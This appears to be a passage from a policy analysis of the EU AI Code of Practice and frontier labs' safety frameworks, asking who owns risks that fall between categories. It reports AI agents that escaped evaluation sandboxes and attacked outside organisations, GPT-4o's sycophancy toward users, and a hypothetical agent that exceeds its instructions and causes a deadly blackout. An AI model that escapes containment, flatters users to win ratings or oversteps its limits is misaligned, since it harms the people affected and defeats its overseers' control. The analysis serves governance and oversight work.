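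Downstream providers have other ways to find out. Article 53 requires the documentation to give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer that has signed the Code must supply the necessary documentation, and any clarifications downstream providers require, within 14 days unless it has a legitimate reason for delay. A downstream provider can therefore ask whether the tests included web access, if it knows that the question matters. The safety chapter's recitals, which explain its principles, also acknowledge the value of agreements to share information with downstream providers. Some developers volunteer more than the Code requires. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, mentions OpenAI's "system cards", which describe how the company tested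 a new model.

Developers have good reason not to tell every customer where a safeguard fails, because some customers would use the information to get past it. That reason is much weaker for withholding test conditions. A line in the Form such as "tested without web access" would be of little use to an attacker, but it would have alerted the product team.

The drafting process may have contributed to the omission. Model developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while downstream providers and other participants met the chairs mainly in four plenary sessions, where few people could speak. But the chairs could hold other meetings, and there is no evidence that downstream providers asked for such a field and did not get it.

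Even the AI Office, which receives the most information, may struggle to use it. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that developers test for biological risks with different methods and baselines and report in different formats, which makes the results hard to compare. Developers have also focused their evaluations on standard releases and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently, though these programmes can change a model's biological risk.

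Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that the AI Office depends on developers' own definitions, and that nobody compels developers to disclose as decisions their choices about what "safe" means or when to stop testing. This goes too far for companies that have signed the safety chapter, which must explain in the risk report how they decided to proceed and keep a record of other key decisions in case the AI Office asks for it. But the AI Office has to know which decisions to ask about, and its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

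### Training data

Suppose a developer collects a million scientific papers from the web to train a model. Its copyright staff want to know whether the developer may use them, and its security staff want to know whether anyone has tampered with them. Its evaluators want to know whether the papers could teach the model something dangerous or contain questions from a test the model will later take. All of them need to examine the same files, but the Code deals with their questions in different places.

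The copyright chapter concerns the rights of authors and publishers. A company that signs it adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, according to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, commits to reducing the risk that its model's output infringes copyright. A dataset can comply with such a policy and still contain instructions for growing a dangerous virus.

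In the *Model Documentation Form*, the developer states whether its data came from sources such as web crawling, users or private datasets. Downstream providers can see this, along with a general account of how the developer cleaned and processed the data. The developer's descriptions of how it checked the data for illegal material and biases go only to the AI Office or national authorities, and only on request, although a downstream provider making a homework tutor, for example, has an interest in both.

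Article 53 requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Act lists this summary among the subjects for the Code, but the AI Office prepared a separate template for it instead of leaving it to the working groups. Developers must use the template whether or not they sign the Code. A developer may therefore describe the same data in the public summary, in the Form and in its risk report.

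Samwald and colleagues mention training data in several places. Measure 3.1 lists reviews of the data, for example for signs of tampering, as one way to gather background information, but the list gives only examples, so a developer can choose other methods. A firmer provision among the security measures requires a developer to check its data for tampering or achieve the same protection in another way. Evaluators must also receive relevant training data "as appropriate" for the risk and the method. Without it, they may be unable to tell whether a high score reflects ability or a memorised answer.

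None of these provisions requires the copyright staff and the evaluators to tell each other what they find. If a publisher complains, for example, the copyright staff might replace its papers with summaries written by another AI model. This may settle the legal problem, but a model trained on the new data may have different abilities. Measure 7.6 of the safety chapter, on updating risk reports, covers a material change in abilities, but only if somebody notices it. The copyright staff would know about the new data first, but the Code doesn't require them to mention it.

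Copyright may also discourage developers from disclosing information that would help safety. This is an inference from how the rules fit together, and no direct evidence supports it yet. A single field of the Form, about 300 words long, covers both how the developer obtained and selected its data and how it acquired the rights to any data from third parties. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to let its lawyers write that answer as narrowly as possible. It also has a reason to limit how many employees can search the data, because their messages about what they find could become evidence.

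Developers may have other reasons for secrecy, such as keeping their methods from competitors or protecting personal data. The Act also requires the authorities to protect confidential information, which reduces the legal risk of answering frankly. Comparing developers that train only on licensed or public-domain material with those that do not could help separate these explanations. If both groups disclose equally little, copyright is probably not the main obstacle.

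### The model and the system built on it

EU law has separate rules for a general-purpose model and for an AI system that contains one. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. But under its recital (b), developers should take into account the software that will contain the model and the computing power available to the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee these, because a model's effects depend on its surroundings.

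Samwald and colleagues turn this principle into several duties. When a developer tests a model, its setup must match the tools and supporting software it expects people to use with the model, including any it knows people already use with similar models. If the developer's own products contain the model, it must monitor the model inside them. It must also be ready to give the AI Office a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

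That qualification matters most when a system changes. A developer must reassess a deliberate change before release, and this rule covers new tools because the chapter's glossary counts a version with different tools as a version of the model. If a downstream provider connects the tool instead, the developer need only update its risk report within a reasonable time after learning of grounds to do so, by which time people may have used the new product for months.

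The developer in this case has a duty to reassess and some authority to act, since it can restrict its licence or withdraw the model, but it may lack the information to do so. The downstream provider has that information, but the safety chapter doesn't require the provider to pass it on. The developer is therefore responsible for a risk it may not know about, as the safeguards team was when the product team added search.

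Incident reporting is divided in the same way. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal, quotes Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* explains that Article 73 requires providers of AI systems to notify the national authorities. A single accident could therefore lead two companies to file separate reports under different articles.

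Developers that have signed the safety chapter have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm, to file a first report after learning that their model was involved in an incident. If a downstream provider's system disrupts a power grid and the provider investigates for 20 days before telling the developer, the developer can report on day 22 and still meet the two-day deadline. The chapter reduces this delay by requiring developers to tell downstream providers about any direct channels for reporting incidents. It also warns that information about the events leading to an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the developer hears of the incident, so developers should keep records in advance. However, a developer may not have access to the logs of another company's product.

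Article 73, which covers the system side of this arrangement, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that make decisions about hiring or credit. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems since Hunton gave August 2026 as the article's starting date. According to 高, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Until then, Article 73 probably has little practical effect, and the AI Office depends largely on model developers to learn about incidents in other companies' products.

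### Provisions that join the parts

The stages within the safety chapter fit together well. Under Measure 1.2, a developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and starts again from identification. Evaluators must also test whether the safeguards work, including against people who try to defeat them, so the team that builds the filters cannot simply declare the problem solved. But the process repeats only if the developer judges the risks unacceptable. At the invented company, the first assessment found little danger, so the process would have stopped until the addition of web search triggered a new assessment.

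Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles, each at a suitable level of the company:

- *oversight*, for example by a committee of the board;
- *ownership*, by executives who run activities such as research or product development;
- *support and monitoring*, by an executive who does not run those activities;
- *assurance*, for example by internal auditors who report to the board.

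This gives every systemic risk an owner on paper. The executives can delegate to managers of particular products or research areas, so a risk that involves two products may have to go to an executive responsible for both. The roles cover only systemic risk, so they exclude staff who handle copyright unless their work bears on that risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for companies, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that part of the commitment most needs clarifying.

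The chapter also covers combined risks. Appendix 1 tells developers to consider whether a risk is "compounding or cascading", meaning that it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions. The glossary defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to the risk "alone or in combination with other factors". A company that examined hacking and persuasion separately, without checking whether one could assist the other, would have trouble showing that it had followed this guidance.

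Measure 4.1 then requires the developer to decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable. This addresses the most obvious criticism of dividing risks into categories, that a company could approve each one separately without assessing them together.

The Code gives developers much less help with judging overall risk than with judging each risk separately. For each of four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), the developer must define measurable tiers. It must then write scenarios, run evaluations and estimate probability and severity for each risk separately. For the overall risk, it only has to explain how it uses the separate criteria to reach a conclusion and justify the result. The chapter does not require an overall tier or scenarios that combine risks.

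Suppose a company accepts any risk whose yearly chance of causing a serious incident is below 3%, and it estimates that chance at 2% for each of the four risks. It would accept all four. If they are independent, the chance of at least one serious incident in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. The 3% limit applies to each risk separately, so it doesn't settle whether 7.8% is acceptable. If the risks are not independent, the separate estimates may also be wrong. A model that is good at manipulating employees makes a successful cyberattack more likely, so the 2% estimate for cyber offence is too low unless the analysts allowed for manipulation.

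One arrangement outside the text that could connect the chapters is the Signatory Taskforce, which the companies that signed the Code set up and the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says its purpose is to have the Code applied coherently. This could mean only that companies interpret each measure in the same way, but members could also use the Taskforce to compare the chapters and find what is missing between them. Since signatories formed it, companies that only build on other developers' models have no obvious way to join.

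Those companies do have a complaints channel, one of three that the Commission opened when its enforcement powers began. 高 reports that a downstream provider can use it to complain about a developer's technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. The channel therefore covers subjects from different chapters, and staff at the AI Office could look for patterns in the complaints. But a downstream provider can complain only once it knows that something is missing.

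### Supervision in late 2026

Responsibility for models, systems and copyright is split among the AI Office, national authorities and the courts. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, though Article 75 of the Act gives the AI Office powers over a system when one company developed both the system and its underlying model. The AI Office can check whether a developer has a copyright policy, but the courts decide whether the developer unlawfully copied a particular book.

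A national authority examining a system may need facts about the model inside it. Under the *Model Documentation Form*, it must ask the AI Office to request them from the developer, and the request may cover only items that are strictly necessary. This protects trade secrets and spares developers requests from 27 countries. But the national official has to know in advance which facts are necessary, and the answer has to come back through the AI Office. Many countries were also slow to prepare. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高.

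Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require corrective measures. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission listed no revised version of the Code in September 2026. It expects to review the text at least every two years, so the first review would come by about mid-2027.

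The first serious test of these powers concerns the boundary between models on the market and models still in the laboratory, rather than a boundary between the three chapters. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed a breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents running on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had caused the breach during an internal evaluation. Anthropic also said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

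*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. Citing that report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

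Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to testing inside a company, which some argue falls under its exemption for research. As written, the Code's safety chapter has a wider scope, since it covers a model's whole life, including development before release. Its security measures include sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to stop a model from escaping. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the Act. If the Act does not apply to internal tests, the AI Office may be unable to enforce the Code's commitments on them.

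Accounts also differ on how the EU learned of the OpenAI incident. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write that OpenAI also informed the AI Office. They argue that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require reports of future ones.

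On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

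## Who in an AI company owns a risk that fits none of its categories?

The Code requires developers to assess systemic risk, but each company writes its own safety framework and names its own decision-makers. A risk outside a company's categories can still have an owner if someone there has both the authority to deal with it and a duty to look for it. It is easy to find out who has that authority at Anthropic and OpenAI, but much harder to find anyone with that duty.

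### The categories

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has four thresholds. The first covers AI that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The second covers AI that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds. The third covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that could automate research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI, though for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

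Cyberattacks are not among the four risk categories in Anthropic's policy, but the company tests for them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the results in a separate section. The policy's list is a minimum, so the company can assess other catastrophic risks without rewriting it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to explain how it meets Californian and EU rules, but it still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach.

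Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve companies in 2025 and found that only Google DeepMind covered all four of its suggested domains: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in April 2026, merges machine-learning research with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

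The same danger can therefore have a category at one company and none at another. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 because it decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria. To qualify, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society has to provide much of the response to persuasive AI but argues that this does not excuse OpenAI. Since persuasion can also help with hacking, somebody working on cybersecurity has to remember to test for it.

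### Why companies keep the categories narrow

A tester can check whether a model has reached a defined level of ability, but can't test it for "all other risks". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described its revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with clearer guidance on how to evaluate and govern them.

Events in August 2026 show the advantage of defining a risk in advance. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how, after a few days of tests on an upcoming model, Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It told the public the next day. OpenAI had already defined "critical" and committed to halting further development at that level, so its staff did not have to start by arguing about whether the results mattered.

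Anthropic wants its policy to concentrate on the most important measures against catastrophic risk, and it covers other legal obligations in separate documents. An early version of the policy required a full round of evaluations every three months. Anthropic found that this pushed teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing, so in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. A rule that reopened every assessment after every product change would put teams under the same pressure.

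Narrow categories are not always testable, though. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of gains into one. If a normal year multiplies "effective" computing power by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

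Despite that detail, the company revised the definition in April and again in July, and it says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged in its published history of the policy that ruling out an earlier form of the threshold took more subjective judgement than it would like. The July revision clarified that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other causes slow it down by as much, leaving overall progress steady.

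### Who decides

At Anthropic, subject experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for releases. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board. The decision needs approval from both the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

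The chief executive can also stop releases that the policy would allow. In November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company had clarified in April that it was free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

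Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, but it cannot block a release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, allowed a model that had reached a critical level to go on general release only after an internal governance body had accepted the safety case for that level. The current version has a new section on governance, but the outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

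Anthropic and OpenAI both name their final decision-makers, so we can ask who would handle four awkward cases. The last column gives the requirements of the Code, which applies to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because all three have signed it.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | The Code requires the company to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds a new category? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose it; the board approves it after consulting the Trust | Chief executive or a delegate | Identify its own systemic risks |
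| Who judges a risk that spans two categories? | Not stated | Chief executive or a delegate, as for any other risk | Consider risks that compound or cascade |
| Who judges total risk? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and the Trust too | Chief executive or a delegate, who accepts any remaining risk | Decide whether overall systemic risk is acceptable |
| Who reopens an assessment after a product change? | Not stated, unless the model itself is significantly more capable | Safety Advisory Group reviews significant changes; chief executive or a delegate decides | Reassess a deliberate change before release, if it could materially undermine the case for accepting the risk |

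"Not stated" means that the public policy doesn't address a point. Anthropic may well have internal rules on both points, and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers legal requirements, may also address them.

As the table shows, the chief executive at both companies can rule on almost any risk that reaches him. But a chief executive does not read evaluation logs, so someone more junior has to notice that two results are related and bring them to him. Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, executives should own the risks in the activities they run, but the company decides which employee looks for related results.

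In the web-search example, the change could trigger a review at OpenAI, because its framework covers significant new features that make an earlier report out of date. Anthropic's policy requires an extra analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a significantly more capable *model*, but adding search doesn't change the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions and could treat the new feature as one of them. Otherwise, the model with search might not be assessed until the next report, up to six months later. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, but the product team would not have breached it by adding search.

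Anthropic gives many people the chance to spot a gap. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and the policy calls for internal reviewers to look for weaknesses in the report's analysis. External review is less certain to catch risks that combine, because Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, provided that at least one of them sees each part. If two risks make each other worse, Anthropic could satisfy this rule without any single outside reviewer reading the chapters on both.

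### An attack that goes further than the attacker wanted

Suppose a criminal wants to extort money from an electricity company. He tells an AI agent to shut down one substation for an hour and then stop. The agent is good at breaking into networks but does not reliably respect limits, so it goes on to break into the control systems of neighbouring companies. The blackout lasts weeks and kills thousands of people, which the criminal never wanted.

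A team that studies misuse might find that an attacker could deliberately cause only short local outages. A team that studies the model's behaviour might find that the agent exceeds its instructions in one task out of 200, but only deletes a few files when it does, because the team tests it on office work. Neither team would predict a catastrophe. But if criminals make ten such attacks a year, the agent exceeds its instructions at the same rate, and the blackout spreads each time it does, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%.

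At Anthropic, the attack falls outside the policy's four thresholds. The agent's behaviour might too, since the misalignment threshold concerns sabotage that raises the odds of a *later* global catastrophe, and even a very deadly blackout may not do that. There is still a place to raise the problem, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, considers harm from misaligned models that customers use. It judges catastrophe less likely there than from Anthropic's own use of the models.

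The evidence would come from several teams. The system card for Opus 5.5 covers cyber abilities in one section and alignment in another. A third section covers the model's behaviour as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, where it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. An analyst would have to combine all three to foresee the blackout. The natural place to do so is the overall assessment in the next Risk Report.

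At OpenAI, the attack falls under cybersecurity. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the 2025 version's attention to misalignment during internal deployment (OpenAI's own use of its models). But the criminal in this example is a customer, so controls on internal use would not stop him. The cyber testers could find the danger themselves only if they kept watching the agent after it achieved the attacker's goal. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a blackout that killed 200 people could fall outside the framework.

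Google DeepMind covers the two halves of the problem in separate domains, one for cyber offence and one that merges misalignment with machine-learning research. A model that sabotages AI research used to fall on the boundary between two domains and now falls within the merged one. But the blackout begins on the boundary between misalignment and cyber offence, which the merger left in place.

All three companies could test for this with fairly few resources by giving an agent a simulated attack with a stated limit, then measuring whether the attack succeeds and whether the agent stops at the limit. The test requires skills from two teams, so one would have to ask the other for help.

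### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 comparison by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, suggests that these gaps are common. It uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. One researcher first scored governance and another scored the other criteria, then two more checked the scores for consistency. The researchers read only the frameworks and scored a phrase like "may consider" lower than a firm promise.

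| | Overall | Identifying risks | Governing risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Median of 12 companies | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 75% |

Every company scored 10% or less on commitments to look for new categories of risk, which is one of the lowest results and the one most directly relevant to unowned risks. Amazon and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, mentioned that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, but no company described a process for finding them.

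Few companies had anyone whose job was to oversee risk as a whole. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The researchers found that independent oversight was largely absent and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto on major steps such as pausing development.

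The bottom row of the table gives some reason for optimism. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, nearly four times the median.

These scores measure promises, and companies may do more or less than they promise. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports them. The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators and covers much more than the frameworks, also rates Google DeepMind above Meta. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third in SaferAI's ranking.

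Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic must now explain in each Risk Report how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. This should help readers notice a missing category, but it does not require anyone to look for one.

### Adding the risks together

Anthropic promises an overall assessment in every Risk Report but, like the Code, gives no method for combining the separate risks. Combining them is hard for several reasons.

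Risks in different categories are measured in different units. A biological weapon kills people directly, sabotage changes the odds of a later catastrophe, and automated research changes how quickly every other danger arrives. A common scale would need a probability and a severity for each, and SaferAI found no company that expressed its risk tolerance that way. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that SaferAI scored set no explicit criteria for accepting misalignment risk, because the company considered its thresholds there exploratory. Anyone adding up the total risk would have had to leave out misalignment or guess at it.

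Even good estimates for each risk would leave the total uncertain, because they don't show how often the disasters would happen together. The four risks above each have a 2% yearly chance. If no two ever happen in the same year, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 8%. If they always happen together, that chance is only 2%, but all four happen in the same year. The expected number of disasters is 0.08 a year in both cases. A company that cares most about avoiding any disaster should prefer the second case, and one that fears a collapse from which society could not recover should prefer the first.

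This calculation assumes that each estimate is right, but in the blackout example both teams' estimates were too low. A decision-maker given reassuring figures for misuse and model behaviour cannot work out the 5% from them, because neither team calculated how the two would interact. Someone has to analyse the interaction as a separate scenario. This may be rare, since Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

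Familiar safety goals can also hide the problem. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An AI company could meet that goal and still allow the blackout, because the blackout required both a criminal and an agent that ignored its limits.

Total risk also depends on other companies. If five developers have models that are equally useful to an attacker, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would barely reduce the danger, because the attacker could use one of the other four. If all five act on that argument, none withdraws its model, even though withdrawing all five might remove most of the danger. SaferAI found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that allowed this kind of comparison with competitors.

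Anthropic's current policy still allows the argument but restricts its use. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small, and it needs the approval of the board and the Trust to rely heavily on the argument. No company has authority over its competitors' releases, so none can own the combined risk. Anthropic proposes that third parties oversee all the relevant developers, decide which of them must make a case for the safety of their systems, and judge whether each case is good enough.

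## Have released AI products already failed this way?

Real failures of released AI products have done far less damage than the invented runaway blackout. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each publicly explained how some of their failures happened. In several cases, a change passed every check the company ran on it, then went wrong in combination with something else.

There is usually a simpler explanation than divided work, which is that somebody forgot a test. If a team could have written the missing test with what it already knew, dividing the work did not cause the failure. Division matters if the test required knowledge held by another group, or if nobody was responsible for running it. The companies rarely mention which teams were involved and do not sort their failures this way, so the classifications below are interpretations of their accounts.

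### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes. In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and the model learns to give answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

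To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal subtracts three points from a flattering answer, and two changes each add two points to it. The model would still lose a point for flattery with either change alone, but would gain a point with both.

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release:

| Check | Result | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Sycophancy, which no release test tracked |
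| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Why it felt off, since sycophancy was not an explicit part of the testing |
| Safety tests | Did not block the launch | Most harms that did not involve a malicious user |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Whether they liked it because it flattered them |

The user trial was a particularly poor check on this update because it measured, among other things, the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, sycophantic models may exploit quirks in the people who judge them. A model that flatters well should therefore also do well in such a trial. People's liking for agreement distorted both the training and the test.

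OpenAI knew about its expert testers' doubts but launched anyway because users in trials had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, usage data and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the older version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when user trials looked good.

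A missing test explains this failure at least as well as the combination of changes does. OpenAI tested both the separate changes and the combined model, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy, and running one on the finished model would probably have caught the problem. The company knew about the danger, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. The division of work helps to explain why the test was missing. OpenAI already had research workstreams on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the release process.

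### Grok's discarded instructions

For several hours on 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and, as Jewish Insider reported, gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, which blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. The update changed code "upstream" of the bot and accidentally restored retired instructions. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led it to give extremist replies to extremist posts.

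According to xAI's full statement, copied on the web page *Groks instructies*, the company first tests a new model alone, then connects it to the bot and tests the two together, including the bot's system prompt. Neither test could have revealed instructions added later, and xAI did not say whether it had repeated the tests for the upstream update. Its staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. They then deleted the instructions, simulated the conversations that had gone wrong, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

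In a letter to members of Congress, xAI's head of legal affairs wrote that the model was unaffected and that the fault was "isolated to the bot's integration layer on X". If so, the case resembles the web-search example, because the system around the model changed while the model stayed the same. If there was a gap between teams, the people responsible for testing the bot probably weren't told about the change. But xAI did not say that different teams were involved. If one team was responsible for both the code and the bot, it failed to retest its own product.

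It's also possible that xAI's explanation is incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to a deliberate change over the 4 July weekend, when xAI added to Grok's published instructions that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". If that change was responsible, the cause was a bad decision, not a gap between teams. Willison (2025), a blogger who follows AI releases, noted that xAI had not published the instructions it later blamed, so outsiders could not have spotted them beforehand.

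Legislators asked xAI whether it had followed a different testing process for the 4 July release and whether any test had shown signs of antisemitism (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*). Senator Rosen's office later published her complaint that xAI had answered none of the letter's questions, although the company replied to a separate group of House members.

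### Three faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company found three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

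The misdirected requests show how one change can worsen an existing fault. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, the fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. The share peaked at 16% after Anthropic changed its load balancing, which spreads requests among servers. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the fault from 5 August to 4 September and the increase from 29 August. A second fault ran from 26 August to 5 September. By 12 September the company had put measures in place against all three faults.

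Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the drop in quality. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes how the resulting mix of complaints pointed to no single cause. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company as saying that privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis, because they restricted engineers' access to users' conversations. Those controls protect users from Anthropic's staff, so removing them would have been a poor remedy. Users could still volunteer examples, and Anthropic said their detailed reports helped it isolate the faults. It said it was changing its internal processes to prevent a repeat.

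The slow diagnosis is an example of information not being passed on. The faults themselves are weaker evidence of gaps between workstreams, because whoever changed the load balancing could not have accounted for a routing fault that nobody had found, and a better test of live answers might have exposed that fault in early August.

A smaller incident in January 2026 suggests that detection depends heavily on the symptom. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) reports that mismatched server settings again sent traffic to the wrong places, but the disruption lasted only about two hours. Software can count the errors that overloaded servers return, but it gets no such signal from slightly worse answers.

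### Three changes to Claude Code

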